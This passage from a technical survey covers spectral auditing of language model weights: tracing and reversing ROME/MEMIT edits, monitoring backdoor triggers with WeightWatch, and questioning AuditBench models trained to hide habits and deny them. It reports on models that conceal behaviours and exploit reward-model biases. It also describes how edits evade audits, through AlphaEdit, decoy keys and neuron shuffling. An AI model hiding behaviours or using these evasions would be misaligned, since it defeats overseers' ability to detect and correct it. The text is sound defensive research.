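The procedure treats every singular value below the edge as noise, but deletion experiments show that this is only roughly true. When Dewage and colleagues zeroed all 112,458 flagged values, those above the edge, in Mistral-7B's attention matrices, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell from 63% to 27%, where guessing gives 25%. In LLaMA-2-7B, they zeroed an equal number of randomly chosen values below the edge, and the score fell from 46% to 33%. In LLaMA-3-8B, zeroing 7,013 such values in the value matrices alone reduced the score to the level of guessing. The deletions above and below the edge used different models, so the drops in score aren't directly comparable, but the models clearly need some of the values that the procedure treats as noise.

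Singular vectors offer a second way to separate learned structure from noise. The entries of a singular vector of a large random matrix look like draws from a normal distribution. *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2022) tested each vector against that prediction and averaged the p-values over 15 neighbouring vectors. In one layer of a small image network, the vectors for the top 14.3% of singular values failed the test. The others looked random, and the boundary between the two groups lay close to the upper end of a Marchenko–Pastur fit.

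This test is of limited use to an auditor. The averaging dilutes one odd vector with 14 ordinary ones. A planted direction passes if its entries happen to look normal. Hundreds of learned directions fail, because the test separates structured directions from random ones and training routinely produces structured ones.

In a second experiment in the same paper, Staats and colleagues deleted singular values from one layer of a convolutional network, smallest first, and measured its accuracy on the training images. When the network had been trained on correct labels, accuracy held until about 90% of the values were gone, but when it had been trained on random labels, which it could only memorise, accuracy dropped sharply after about 30%. The memorised labels depended on intermediate singular values whose vectors looked random. A planted fact resembles a random label in that it doesn't follow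 from anything else in the data. If it is stored the same way, which no one has shown for language models, a search limited to outliers would miss it.

The smallest singular values had no measurable effect in the image networks. In 2024, however, the same three researchers reported that removing them from pretrained language transformers made predictions worse. Removing them after fine-tuning did more damage, which suggests that fine-tuning had used that part of the spectrum. An auditor therefore can't rely on the largest singular values alone to detect a change to a language model.

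### How ROME changes a matrix

ROME edits are an exception because of how they are computed. ROME treats an MLP writer W as a lookup table. When the model reads "the Space Needle", the MLP's neurons form a particular pattern of activity at the last token of the name. This pattern is the key k. The matrix turns it into the value Wk. The editor searches for a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris", and then changes W so that k produces v*. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, write the change as

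ΔW = r kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k), where r = v* − Wk.

The column r is the correction, meaning the difference between the value the editor wants and the value the layer already gives. Everything the edit adds to the residual stream is a multiple of r. The matrix C is the sum of kᵢkᵢᵀ over many keys kᵢ from ordinary text, usually Wikipedia, so it reflects which neurons such text activates. Multiplying kᵀ by C⁻¹ gives a row that puts little weight on those neurons and more on the ones that distinguish the subject. The denominator is a single number that makes ΔWk equal r. Of all the changes that satisfy this condition, the one given by ROME's formula alters the outputs for the sampled keys least.

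Suppose an MLP has two neurons, and ordinary text activates the first ten times as strongly as the second, so that C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the subject activates both equally, k = (1, 1). The row is then (0.01, 1)/1.01, or about (0.01, 0.99), so the edit depends almost entirely on the second neuron's activation.

The edit's only nonzero singular value is

β = ‖r‖ ‖C⁻¹k‖ / (kᵀC⁻¹k),

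which is never less than ‖r‖/‖k‖. In the example it is 0.99‖r‖ instead of 0.71‖r‖, so protecting ordinary text makes the edit stronger and easier to see. The correction can itself be large, because the search for v* pushes the new answer towards certainty. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, compared the probability that GPT-2 XL gives to original facts before editing with the probability it gives to the replacements afterwards. The averages were 0.045 and 0.87. The edited layer's own contribution to the answer's score rose from 0.13 to 4.55.

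### Detecting, tracing and reversing ROME edits

*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* tests what can be learned about single-fact edits from the edited matrix alone, using four models. It first compares the direction shared by all rows of ΔW with the corresponding direction in each singular component of the edited matrix (one singular value together with its two vectors). In GPT-2 XL, the top component's direction nearly matches the edit's, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. In Llama 3, the similarity is only 0.20, and the edit is spread over several of the top components.

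| Model | Similarity of top component to the edit | New answer recovered from the matrix | Original answer restored by removing one component | Best restoration (components removed) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.98 | 99.4% | 87% | 95% (11) |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.77 | 97.6% | 32% | 80% (14) |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.20 | 96.5% | 5% | 80% (15) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | lower than GPT-J | 91.2% | 32% | 63% (10) |

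To reverse an edit, the researchers deleted the top few components of the edited matrix. They tried this on 310 facts per model and counted a reversal as successful when the model's next token matched the original model's. Removing an edit was easier than restoring the old answer. In Llama 3, deleting 15 components left only 6% of the edits working, and scores on six standard language tasks stayed about the same. In Qwen2.5, about a quarter of the edits still worked.

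Tracing means finding the planted answer without knowing the question. The researchers fed the model a fixed, meaningless input of five extra tokens and trained one of its layers so that the model would output the planted answer whenever they swapped in an edited matrix. They trained on 600 edited matrices and tested on 300 others. On 330 further edits involving kinds of fact absent from the training set, accuracy ranged from 87% to nearly 100%, depending on the model.

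An auditor who has only the suspect model could not build this decoder as the study did, because the 600 training matrices came from editing clean copies of the original. The auditor could instead add practice edits to the suspect's matrix, but the study does not test that. The accuracy figures also come only from edited matrices, and a decoder trained to output an answer will output one for a clean matrix too.

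The study uses two signals to decide whether a matrix has been edited. One is the average cosine similarity between the matrix's rows. In the GPT models, over 80% of the rows of ΔW point the same way, so adding ΔW makes the matrix's rows more similar. For one kind of fact in GPT-2 XL, the average similarity rose more than 175-fold, which made the edited layer stand out from the model's other layers. In Llama 3, about half the rows of ΔW point one way and half point the opposite way, and the average didn't rise significantly.

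The other signal comes from the model's behaviour. The researchers delete the top components, increasing the number from 0 to 15. At each step the model continues the same 100 unrelated Wikipedia passages by five tokens, and the researchers count the different continuations per passage. GPT-J averaged 1.37 with clean weights and 2.46 with edited ones, and Llama 3 averaged 1.36 and 1.84. The study reports no false positive rate, so an auditor can't tell how often a clean model would score 1.84. Scores from a model's own unedited layers could provide a rough null distribution.

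### Edits that hide better

MEMIT extends ROME to many facts and usually spreads the change over several layers. Its formula, as Sun and colleagues give it, is

ΔW = R Kᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹,

where the columns of K are the keys of all the edited facts and the columns of R are the corrections. For a single fact this reduces to ROME's formula with 1 added to the denominator, so for the same correction the change to each matrix is weaker. AlphaEdit goes further and restricts the edit to input directions that the sampled ordinary keys do not use.

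MEMIT and AlphaEdit edits are harder to detect from the edited matrices than ROME edits. For MEMIT, *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* reports that the decoder recovered 91% of new answers in Qwen2.5 and 66% in Mistral-7B, and that deleting top components restored at most 55% and 75% of the original answers, respectively. For AlphaEdit, the decoder recovered under 3% of new answers. Deleting components restored 81% of the original answers in GPT-2 XL and 64% in Llama 3, but this required deleting 475 and 2,162 components per edited matrix, respectively. The Llama 3 figure is about half the spectrum, so the edit was not an outlier among the components. Someone trying to avoid this kind of audit would therefore choose AlphaEdit over ROME.

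For both ROME and MEMIT, zeroing the weights at a single set of positions in the edited matrix can undo most edits, a shared property that does not depend on singular values. Holmov and colleagues trained one mask to select these positions on 3,000 edits and tested it on 1,700 others. For ROME, a mask over 10% of the positions made the original answer more likely than the planted one in 82% of the test edits in GPT-2 XL and 79% in a 3-billion-weight Llama model. In Qwen2.5, a mask over 15.3% of the positions did so in 68%. For MEMIT, masks over 4.5% to 8.8% of one edited layer reversed 70% to 78% of the edits.

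When they applied the mask while ROME was making new edits, the success rate of editing fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that the edits do not overwrite the old fact. Instead, they think the edited layer writes an exaggerated signal and later attention layers concentrate on it, which keeps the old fact from reaching the output. This would explain why one mask can undo edits to unrelated facts. The test facts came from the same ten relations as the training facts, though, so the experiment doesn't show that the mask works on other kinds of fact. Training the mask also requires the original model. An auditor could then apply the trained mask to other suspect models made from that base and check whether their answers flip, but would need to know how often answers flip in a clean model.

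### What an edit reveals about its subject

ROME's formula also lets an auditor identify the subject of an edit. Multiplying ΔW by C cancels C⁻¹ and leaves a matrix whose rows are all multiples of kᵀ. The key k depends mostly on the subject's name rather than the rest of the prompt, so the auditor can run candidate names through the model in a generic sentence and find the one whose key best aligns with these rows. If several facts were edited, the rows are combinations of several keys, and the auditor checks how much of each candidate's key lies in the space the rows span.

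Sun and colleagues tried this on batches of 10 to 100 edits in three models, using candidate lists that included the true subjects. They recovered 93% to 100% of the subjects for both MEMIT and AlphaEdit, even though the decoder that uses only the edited matrix fails on AlphaEdit. Their method uses ΔW, so it needs the original weights. For a ROME edit in GPT-2 XL, the top singular component of the edited matrix is close enough to ΔW that it might work in its place. Nobody seems to have tried this substitution, and in Llama 3 the top component is a poor match for ΔW.

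An editor who expects such an audit can mislead the auditor. Sun and colleagues describe a defence that mixes the keys of unrelated decoy subjects into the edit while preserving the edit's effect on the true keys. Without the defence, the 100 edited subjects had an average rank of 50.8 in the candidate list, where 50.5 would mean they filled the top 100 places. With moderately strong decoys, their average rank was 394, and the MEMIT edits still worked 96% of the time.

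### Recovering or identifying the missing original

An auditor can sometimes reconstruct the original model from several models fine-tuned from it. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen showed in 2024 that this can work when the models were made with low-rank adapters, even if each trainer released only the merged result. Their procedure starts from a guess at the base matrix, such as the average of the models. It subtracts the guess from each model, keeps the top few singular components of each difference as an estimate of that model's adapter, removes the estimated adapters and averages what remains. Repeating these steps brings the guess closer to the base. They demonstrated the procedure on an aligned version of Mistral and on the image generator Stable Diffusion.

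In exact arithmetic, an auditor can recover the original weights W from three models, W + M₁, W + M₂ and W + M₃, if the adapters M₁, M₂ and M₃ act through unrelated directions. Subtracting the second model from the first leaves M₁ − M₂, and subtracting the third from the first leaves M₁ − M₃. These differences share only the input and output directions of M₁. Knowing those directions lets the auditor separate M₁ from M₂ in the first difference, then subtract M₁ from the first model to get W. Rounding in the released weights makes the result less accurate, so more models help in practice.

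This method recovers only what the models have in common. If someone planted a backdoor in the base before the adapters were trained, the recovered matrix will contain it, and subtracting that matrix from the suspect will hide the backdoor. The method also fails on full fine-tunes, which don't differ from the base by a low-rank matrix. But an auditor with three adapter-based relatives can recover the base from them and compare a fully fine-tuned suspect with it.

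More often the original is public, but the auditor doesn't know which model it is. GhostSpec, a fingerprinting method from 2025, multiplies attention's query matrix with its key matrix and its value matrix with its output matrix, then identifies the original from the singular values of the products. It uses products because someone can disguise a copied model by changing both matrices in a pair in ways that cancel out when they are multiplied. In its published tests, the fingerprints still matched after fine-tuning, pruning and deliberate disguise. After identifying the base model, the auditor can download it and compare the suspect's new singular directions with it directly.

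The same stability makes such a fingerprint almost useless for finding a small change. A rank-one change to a query matrix changes its product with the key matrix by a matrix of rank at most one, so the new singular value ranked i must lie between the old values ranked i − 1 and i + 1. Only the largest can move far. In a 4096 by 4096 noise matrix, a change at one and a half times the detection threshold produces a clear outlier but shifts the vector of singular values by only about 0.3% of its norm. Stable rank, which depends heavily on the largest value, falls by about 15%, from 1,024 to roughly 870. In a trained matrix whose largest singular value is already well above the planted one, stable rank would hardly change either. A suspect model whose fingerprint matches a known base model almost certainly came from it, but the match doesn't show whether anyone has since planted a fact or a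 backdoor.

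## Examining the weight difference when the original is available

An auditor who has the base model can subtract its weights from the suspect model's, which removes everything the two share, including the base model's own outliers. The difference, ΔW, is the sum of all later changes to the weights. If someone only added a low-rank change, ΔW is that change plus rounding errors. If the model also went through an ordinary fine-tune, the planted change has to stand out from the fine-tune's other changes.

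### The noise floor after subtraction

Many published language models use 16 bits for each weight. One common format, bfloat16, keeps eight significant binary digits, so neighbouring values differ by 0.4% to 0.8%. If the base model's weights look like Gaussian noise with standard deviation w, rounding them to this format causes errors with a standard deviation of about 0.0015w. In a 4096 by 4096 matrix, these errors have a largest singular value of about 0.2w. A rank-one change of strength 64w is right at the detection threshold when the auditor has only the suspect model's weights. After the auditor subtracts the original weights, the same change is more than 300 times larger than the largest singular value of the rounding errors.

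Rounding erases part of a much weaker change. If someone adds a change of strength 6.4w to a bfloat16 matrix and saves the result in the same format, the typical entry should move by about 0.0016w before rounding, which is less than half the usual step between neighbouring values. More than half of the entries therefore round back to the base model's value. The entries that move still follow the signs of the original pattern, so the top singular vectors of ΔW stay close to the planted directions, but ΔW no longer has rank one. The erased part of the change doesn't affect the model's behaviour either, because the model runs on the rounded weights.

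The two files also need to use the same number format. If the base model comes in 32 bits and the suspect in 16, subtracting them directly puts a rounding error in nearly every entry, so the auditor should first round the base model to 16 bits. Compression to four bits causes much larger errors, roughly 0.1w, which raise the threshold to about 6w unless the auditor can compress the base model the same way.

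The rest of the fine-tune usually matters more than rounding. If it moves every entry by a small unrelated amount with standard deviation 0.01w, the threshold is 0.64w, a hundredth of what it was without the base model. But fine-tuning also moves the weights along a few strong directions. Subtracting the base weights doesn't remove these changes, and they can look just like a planted one.

### Aligning, subtracting and decomposing

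Subtracting one model's weights from the other's only makes sense if the neurons are in the same order in both. Someone can shuffle an MLP's neurons by applying the same permutation to the rows of its input matrices and the columns of its output matrix. This hides a change from weight-based methods, but *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) notes that the size of ΔW would reveal the shuffling. Two unrelated matrices with the same Frobenius norm differ by about 1.41 times that norm, whereas light fine-tuning changes the weights by a small fraction of their norm.

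An auditor can often undo the reordering of neurons. After a light fine-tune, a neuron's row in an MLP reader has a cosine similarity close to 1 with its row in the base model, while rows from unrelated neurons have a similarity near zero. Matching each row to its most similar counterpart therefore recovers the order. For attention, where someone can disguise the individual matrices, the auditor can compare the matrix products that GhostSpec uses.

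With the models aligned, the auditor computes the difference ΔW between each pair of matrices, then takes the singular value decomposition of each ΔW. The size of ΔW relative to the base matrix shows where the training or editing took place. The singular values often show what kind of change it was.

| Pattern in ΔW | Likely source |
| --- | --- |
| Zero everywhere except one MLP writer, where a single singular value dominates | A one-fact edit such as ROME |
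| The same number of large singular values in every changed matrix, then a sudden drop to the rounding floor | A merged adapter, whose rank is that number |
| A continuous bulk with some outliers above it | A full fine-tune |
| About 1.4 times the size of the base matrix | Reordered neurons, or the wrong base model |

Stable rank summarises the singular values in one number, which needs careful interpretation when there is a bulk. Adding a rank-one change at four times the detection threshold to a 4096 by 4096 noise matrix reduces its stable rank from about 1,024 to about 228, although the change accounts for 0.4% of the squared norm. A matrix with a stable rank in the hundreds can therefore contain a very strong planted direction, so the auditor should also look at the individual singular values.

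The last step is to examine the top singular vectors. The auditor can try using the logit lens to decode the output directions of a matrix that writes to the residual stream, or can run the suspect model to see which inputs produce activations along them.

### Gupta's argument from rank

An outlier in ΔW shows that the change has structure, but harmless training may also produce structure. In *The Spectral Geometry of Misalignment*, Gupta (2026) proposes using rank to distinguish harmless training from a fine-tune that gives the model a hidden harmful objective. The paper is a self-published theoretical proposal and contains no experiments.

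Gupta first splits ΔW into a diffuse part, whose entries are independent noise with standard deviation σ, and a structured part that acts through r directions with strengths β₁ to βᵣ. Gupta makes this assumption about ΔW rather than the trained weights themselves because the weights have too much structure to be treated as noise. The assumption fits full fine-tunes at best. An adapter's ΔW has no diffuse part, and so no bulk for an outlier to rise above. Gupta therefore excludes adapters from the test.

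Let p be the longer side of the matrix and q the shorter. Gupta defines γ = q/p, which is 1 for a square matrix and smaller for an elongated one. A direction with relative strength θ = β²/(pσ²) produces an outlier if θ > √γ. Substituting for θ and γ gives β > σ(pq)^(1/4), the detection threshold from random-matrix theory.

The total τ is the sum of the θ values over all r directions. Equivalently, it is the squared Frobenius norm of the structured part divided by pσ². If the structured part spreads evenly over its r directions, each one has relative strength τ/r. All of them are visible if τ/r is greater than √γ, and none of them is otherwise. The structured part is therefore visible only if its rank is below

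r* = τ/√γ.

Gupta gives values of r* for the matrix shapes of a typical seven-billion-weight transformer.

| Matrix | Shape | γ | r* when τ = 4 | r* when τ = 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention query, key, value and output | 4096 × 4096 | 1.00 | 4.0 | 16.0 |
| MLP gate, up and down | 11008 × 4096 | 0.372 | 6.6 | 26.2 |

In a square matrix with τ = 16, a rank-one change has a strength of 256σ and produces an outlier at 272σ, more than twice the edge of the bulk. If a change of the same total size is spread equally over four directions, each has a strength of 128σ and produces an outlier near 160σ. If it is spread equally over sixteen, each has a strength of exactly 64σ and none separates from the bulk.

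The mathematics up to this point is standard, but the conclusion depends on the further premise that a harmful objective changes the weights in few directions, while a harmless fine-tune of the same size spreads its change over many. If that premise holds, only the harmful fine-tune produces an outlier. Gupta states that nobody has tested it and that the method fails if harmless fine-tunes are equally concentrated.

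Gupta supports the premise with evidence from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow harmful task makes it misbehave much more widely. Other researchers found that a rank-one adapter is enough to cause this. But Hu and colleagues found that rank one or two can be enough for ordinary tasks in GPT-3, so the same kind of evidence exists for harmless training. Neither result shows how concentrated the weight change would be in a full fine-tune, where nothing restricts its rank.

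The structured parts in the table are also very small. The structured part's squared norm is τ/q times the diffuse part's, or only 0.4% of it when τ = 16. At 10%, τ would be about 410, and so would r* in a square matrix. Allowing for the higher threshold that Forner and colleagues found for many directions at once might roughly halve that figure. A harmless fine-tune would still have to spread its structure evenly over a couple of hundred directions to stay hidden. As Gupta acknowledges, one direction much stronger than the others would be enough to reveal it.

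Gupta's procedure rescales the two weight differences to the same Frobenius norm to make the comparison fair, but this doesn't change the outcome of the test. Rescaling ΔW multiplies β and σ by the same factor, so every θ stays the same. Two fine-tunes with equal norms can still have very different values of τ, because more of the change in one is diffuse. A fair experiment would need to compare a harmless and a harmful full fine-tune of the same base model, trained with the same recipe, and measure the structured and diffuse parts separately.

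Gupta's proposed method for getting a null distribution of the largest singular value is useful whether or not the premise holds. It shuffles the entries of ΔW or flips their signs at random, recomputes the largest singular value, and repeats this many times, with no assumption about the distribution of the entries. Flipping signs looks like the better choice because it keeps the size of each entry in place. If some rows of ΔW have larger entries than others, the null will then include the outliers that those rows produce by themselves, whereas shuffling spreads their entries over the whole matrix. Either null represents a fine-tune with no structure at all, so the test will probably reject it for most real fine-tunes.

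### How concentrated ordinary fine-tunes are

Because of how training works, there is reason to expect the weight difference to be concentrated in a few directions for both harmless and harmful fine-tunes. When a model trains on one token, the change to a matrix is a column times a row. The row is the input the matrix received, and the column depends on the error in the model's prediction. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that if the input to the matrix stays the same, any number of training steps adds up to a rank-one change, because every step has the same row.

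When a network trains on many different inputs, whatever they have in common accumulates in the weight difference. Suppose 600 inputs each consist of a shared vector of length 1 and an unrelated vector of length 1. If the errors are similar, the shared parts add up to a length of 600, while the unrelated parts add up to only about 24. The shared part could be a trigger phrase, but it could also be a standard greeting or a block of instructions that a company puts at the start of every training example. A concentrated weight difference therefore reflects repetition in the training data, which may be harmless.

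Measurements of full fine-tunes support the same conclusion. *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation* (2025) reports that full fine-tuning mainly enlarges the top singular values of the weight matrices and leaves the rest largely intact. The top singular vectors turn towards task-specific directions, while the others stay stable. The paper concludes that fine-tuning concentrates what the model learns about a task in a few directions.

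This counts against Gupta's premise but doesn't settle the matter, because the measurements are of the fine-tuned matrices' singular values, while the premise is about those of ΔW. A diffuse change hardly affects a large matrix's individual singular values. For example, a diffuse change with standard deviation 0.01w typically shifts each large singular value of a 4096 by 4096 matrix by only about 0.01w, even though the largest singular value of the change itself is 1.28w. A fine-tune could therefore contain a large diffuse part that these measurements would miss. The work by Staats and colleagues on small singular values also suggests that fine-tuning makes some use of the weaker directions.

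In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024), Shuttleworth and colleagues compared models trained on the same tasks with LoRA adapters and with full fine-tuning. The matrices trained with LoRA contained new singular vectors, with large singular values, that resembled none of the base model's. They call these intruder dimensions and did not find them after full fine-tuning. Random-matrix theory predicts something similar, because a low-rank change that is unrelated to the existing weights and strong enough to pass the threshold introduces its own singular vectors. If an auditor finds a strong new direction in a suspect model's matrix, it may therefore show only that someone used an adapter.

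Stable rank varies widely even among models with planted behaviours. AuditBench is a collection of 56 test models trained with LoRA to have hidden habits and to deny them. In one of its adapters, most matrices have stable ranks between 1 and 2, so the top component of each accounts for at least half of its squared norm. Adapters trained on documents describing a habit tend to have lower stable ranks than those trained on conversations demonstrating it. A separate test model, which learned to exploit dozens of biases in the system that scored its answers, has much higher stable ranks than the AuditBench models. The variety of the training data seems to affect stable rank more than whether the behaviour is harmful.

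There is therefore little evidence that a low rank or an isolated outlier identifies a harmful change. An auditor still needs a null distribution from clean fine-tunes of the same base model for comparison.

### Watching activations along the top directions

Zhong and Raghunathan's method, WeightWatch, uses the top directions of ΔW to monitor a suspect model as it processes incoming text. It flags inputs that produce unusual activity along a direction that fine-tuning changed strongly. It does not try to decide from the spectrum whether the model has a backdoor.

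The method uses only the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream. It takes the top 20 left singular vectors of each matrix's ΔW, giving 40 directions per layer. For each token, it computes the cosine similarity between the residual stream after the layer and each of that layer's directions. It leaves out the last three layers for numerical stability, so it monitors 1,160 directions in a 32-layer model such as Llama 2 7B, which was used in all the backdoor tests.

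To calibrate, the method runs ordinary conversations through the suspect model and records the lowest and highest similarity for each direction, with separate ranges for the user's tokens and the model's own. It flags a new conversation if any token's similarity falls outside its range by more than 0.01, then widens the range to include that value. For the backdoor tests, Zhong and Raghunathan drew 50,000 samples from two collections of chatbot conversations, WildChat and UltraChat, and set aside the last tenth to measure false positives.

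The false positive rate has a simple upper bound. If n conversations come from the same source, the newest is equally likely to have any rank among them, so for a given direction it sets a new maximum with probability 1/n and a new minimum with the same probability. With t directions, the chance that it causes a false alarm is at most 2t/n. This is about 5% for 1,160 directions and 45,000 conversations, or 10% with separate ranges for user and model tokens. The measured rates were below 1%, presumably because many directions reach their extremes on the same conversations and because of the 0.01 margin.

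The test models comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. Some came from earlier projects, which used LoRA or reinforcement learning with poisoned human feedback. Zhong and Raghunathan trained the full fine-tunes themselves, on 1,252 examples. The table gives the share of triggered prompts that the method flagged before the model replied, and the share flagged by the end of the reply.

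| Training method | Trigger | Flagged before reply | Flagged by end of reply | False positives on ordinary chats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LoRA | One phrase | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | Several phrases, all required | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | Any one of several phrases | 27% | 67% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | "Discussing OpenAI" | 97% | 100% | 0.20% |
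| Full fine-tune (15 checkpoints) | One phrase | 100% | 100% | 0.56% |
| Full fine-tune (15 checkpoints) | Two phrases, both required | 100% | 100% | 0.59% |
| Full fine-tune (15 checkpoints) | Either of two phrases | 93% | 93% | 0.60% |
| Poisoned feedback (5 models) | One phrase | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

The paper's text gives the detection rate as 93% to 100%, which leaves out the LoRA model at 67%. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute that result to its triggers, which include "2024" and "OpenAI". Both are common in ordinary conversations, so calibration would already have widened the ranges to include them. When they retrained the model with three rare phrases as triggers, the share flagged before the reply rose to 53%, but the share flagged by the end rose only to 70%, so common trigger words can't be the whole explanation.

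The rates also depend on how well the backdoor was trained. An earlier version of the paper tested models fully fine-tuned on another project's dataset, and the method had flagged 99%, 56% and 73% of triggered prompts for the three kinds of trigger by the end of the reply. Zhong and Raghunathan replaced those models because they often produced incoherent text. The new models are a fairer test of a competent attack, but the earlier rates show that the method can miss many triggered prompts in a badly trained model.

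Subtracting the original model's weights greatly improves detection in some models. Zhong and Raghunathan repeated the test on the five poisoned-feedback models with singular vectors from the suspect's own matrices instead of from ΔW. They dropped the most extreme 0.01% of calibration similarities at each end of every range, which narrowed the ranges enough that about 10% of ordinary conversations raised an alarm. Even so, by the end of the reply the method had flagged only 7%, 43% and 45% of the triggered prompts in three of the models, although it flagged all of them in the other two. The 7% rate is no better than flagging conversations at random. With ΔW, the method flagged at least 99% of the triggered prompts in all five models.

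### What an alarm means

In one of the poisoned-feedback models, a single direction cleanly separates prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, whether or not the request is harmful. It is only the twelfth strongest direction in the attention output matrix of layer 4, so searching only for the largest singular value would have missed it.

In the full fine-tunes, Zhong and Raghunathan saved each model every 100 training steps, and the backdoors became reliable at around step 250. When the trigger was a single phrase, the method already flagged every triggered prompt at step 100. The directions were apparently responding to a phrase that training had made distinctive, before it reliably changed the model's behaviour. A harmless phrase repeated throughout the training data might be flagged too.

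Removing the directions while the model runs gives stronger evidence that some of them matter to behaviour. When an input raises an alarm, the method can remove the residual stream's component along the direction responsible before the stream reaches the next layer. Zhong and Raghunathan tried this on models that other researchers had trained to forget certain subjects. That training had lowered the accuracy of one model, Zephyr-RMU, on questions about hazardous biology from 63.7% to 31.2%. Removing the flagged directions raised it to 56.2% with little effect on general knowledge, although this required settings that also flagged 8.5% of ordinary inputs. The same treatment largely failed on a model trained to forget Harry Potter, which mentioned the series again but named the wrong author.

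Detection was also less consistent on these models than on backdoors. By the end of the reply, the method had flagged 91% of the questions about Harry Potter, 95% of the harmful requests to a third model, and only 36% of the questions on Zephyr-RMU's forgotten subjects. False positive rates on ordinary conversations ranged from 0.7% to 1.8%. A change that affects a whole subject seems harder to detect reliably than one tied to an exact phrase.

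The false positive rates are per conversation, so they don't measure how often the method would wrongly flag a clean model. At a rate of 0.5%, 10,000 harmless conversations produce about 50 alarms whether or not the model has a backdoor. Somebody has to read the flagged conversations to find out what caused the alarms. If nobody acts on the alarms, later uses of the same trigger may go undetected, because the ranges widen to include each flagged conversation.

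Zhong and Raghunathan also used the directions to audit three popular chat models, comparing each with the base version its developer had released. They ran one million conversations through each model and collected those most and least similar to each direction. A language model then summarised what the collected conversations had in common. The summaries mentioned emoji 26 times for Qwen 2.5, once for OLMo and twice for Llama 3.1. On 50 prompts suited to emoji, Qwen used them in half of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. In all three models, some directions corresponded to writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. The top directions in these ordinary products thus correspond to recognisable subjects and habits, as one would expect if harmless fine-tuning is concentrated too.

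OLMo's developers publish its training data, so the summaries could be checked against it. Midjourney content made up only about 0.1% of the sampled examples but appeared in three of roughly 1,000 summaries. Political content was more common, at 1.7% to 3.7% of the examples, yet no summary mentioned it. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that the political examples may not have changed the model's behaviour much. Alternatively, the summaries may have missed the political content, since many directions respond to a mixture of subjects and each summary was limited to ten words.

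This kind of audit misses a backdoor if the trigger never occurs in the text, and the directions alone don't reveal the trigger. The method is better suited to someone who runs the model as a service and can check every input as it arrives. It still checks only the top 20 directions in each writer, so it can miss changes in weaker directions.

### Keeping only the strongest component

An auditor can also use the decomposition to build a modified model and question it. Each AuditBench model had two stages of training, one that instilled a habit and another that taught the model not to admit it. If the habit is in the strongest singular component of each ΔW and the denial is in the weaker ones, deleting the weaker components should leave a model that has the habit and will talk about it.

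Researchers tested this idea, called rank-one truncation, on all 56 AuditBench models, which cover 14 habits, such as deferring to users or forming an emotional bond with them. For each model, they reduced every adapter matrix to its top singular component, added the result to the base model, and gave the resulting model 15 prompts inviting it to admit to something unusual. GPT-5 read the answers and proposed ten possible habits. A second language model counted the attempt as a success if any of the ten matched the real one. The researchers repeated the experiment nine times.

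One habit was to give only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, and to behave normally with everyone else. When asked to confess a quirk in private, the model with its full adapter answered vaguely that it sometimes hedged too much. With the truncated adapter, it answered that it might be too agreeable towards people with certain professional affiliations, and suggested checking by posing first as an AI researcher and then as an ordinary user.

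Truncation's success rate was 85% to 98% for models that had learned their habit from documents describing it, but 18% to 38% for those that had learned it from example conversations, close to what auditors achieved without the method. Failures were concentrated among habits that appear only in certain contexts. Averaged over all the models, truncation did better than the other tools tested on AuditBench, but unlike them, it needs the base model.

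The difference may have little to do with singular values. Before they were trained to deny their habits, the models trained on documents confessed 59% of the time and those trained on conversations only 10.5%. Documents state the habit in words, so a model trained on them can presumably describe it, whereas example conversations only show it. At best, truncation would undo the training in denial, which would help little if the model could not describe its habit in the first place.

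The researchers also say they have not confirmed their explanation for the successes. Truncation weakens the whole adapter as well as simplifying it, and the denial might be the more fragile of the two behaviours. Scaling down the full adapter by the same amount would test this. The scores also don't measure false positives, because GPT-5 always made ten guesses and would have done so even for a clean model. An auditor using the method would need to put the same questions to a truncated harmless fine-tune and check its answers for confessions.

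A single component is not enough when the model has learned many habits. The researchers tried the method on the test model trained to exploit 52 biases in the system that scored its answers. With one component per matrix, GPT-5 identified none of the biases. With two components it identified three, and with three components it again identified three and also worked out that the habits came from the scoring system. Three is a modest result, given that GPT-5 had ten guesses and so could identify at most ten biases. These results suggest trying several ranks, especially where the stable rank is high. A backdoor like the one in the twelfth direction of the poisoned-feedback model might need even more components, and questioning that model without its trigger would probably reveal nothing at any rank.

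## Telling a planted change from ordinary fine-tuning

Almost every fine-tune leaves strong directions in the weight difference ΔW, so finding some in a suspect model is weak evidence that anyone planted a backdoor. The auditor needs to know whether the suspect's ΔW is unusual among clean fine-tunes of the same base model. One approach is to train a classifier on many clean and backdoored models. Another is to measure how much clean models differ from one another and check whether the suspect falls outside that range. Both have worked on small test collections, but those collections contain too few clean models to show that either would be reliable for large-scale screening.

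### Why random noise is the wrong null

Gupta proposes a null made by randomly shuffling the entries of ΔW, which represents a fine-tune with no structure. If ΔW is 4096 by 4096 and its entries have a root-mean-square size of σ, the largest singular value after shuffling is about 128σ, the upper edge of the singular values for pure noise.

Suppose a harmless fine-tune puts 1% of the squared norm of ΔW into one direction, perhaps because every training example began with the same instructions. That direction has a strength of about 410σ and produces an outlier near 420σ, more than three times the largest value expected under the null. Even 0.03% of the squared norm in one direction would exceed a 1% cutoff. The test therefore flags nearly any fine-tune whose training examples had something in common.

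Adapters always fail the shuffling test, whatever they learned. A rank-16 adapter has only 16 nonzero singular values, and their squares add up to the squared norm, (4096σ)². The largest is therefore at least 1,024σ, eight times the largest after shuffling. Randomly flipping the signs of the entries instead has the same problem.

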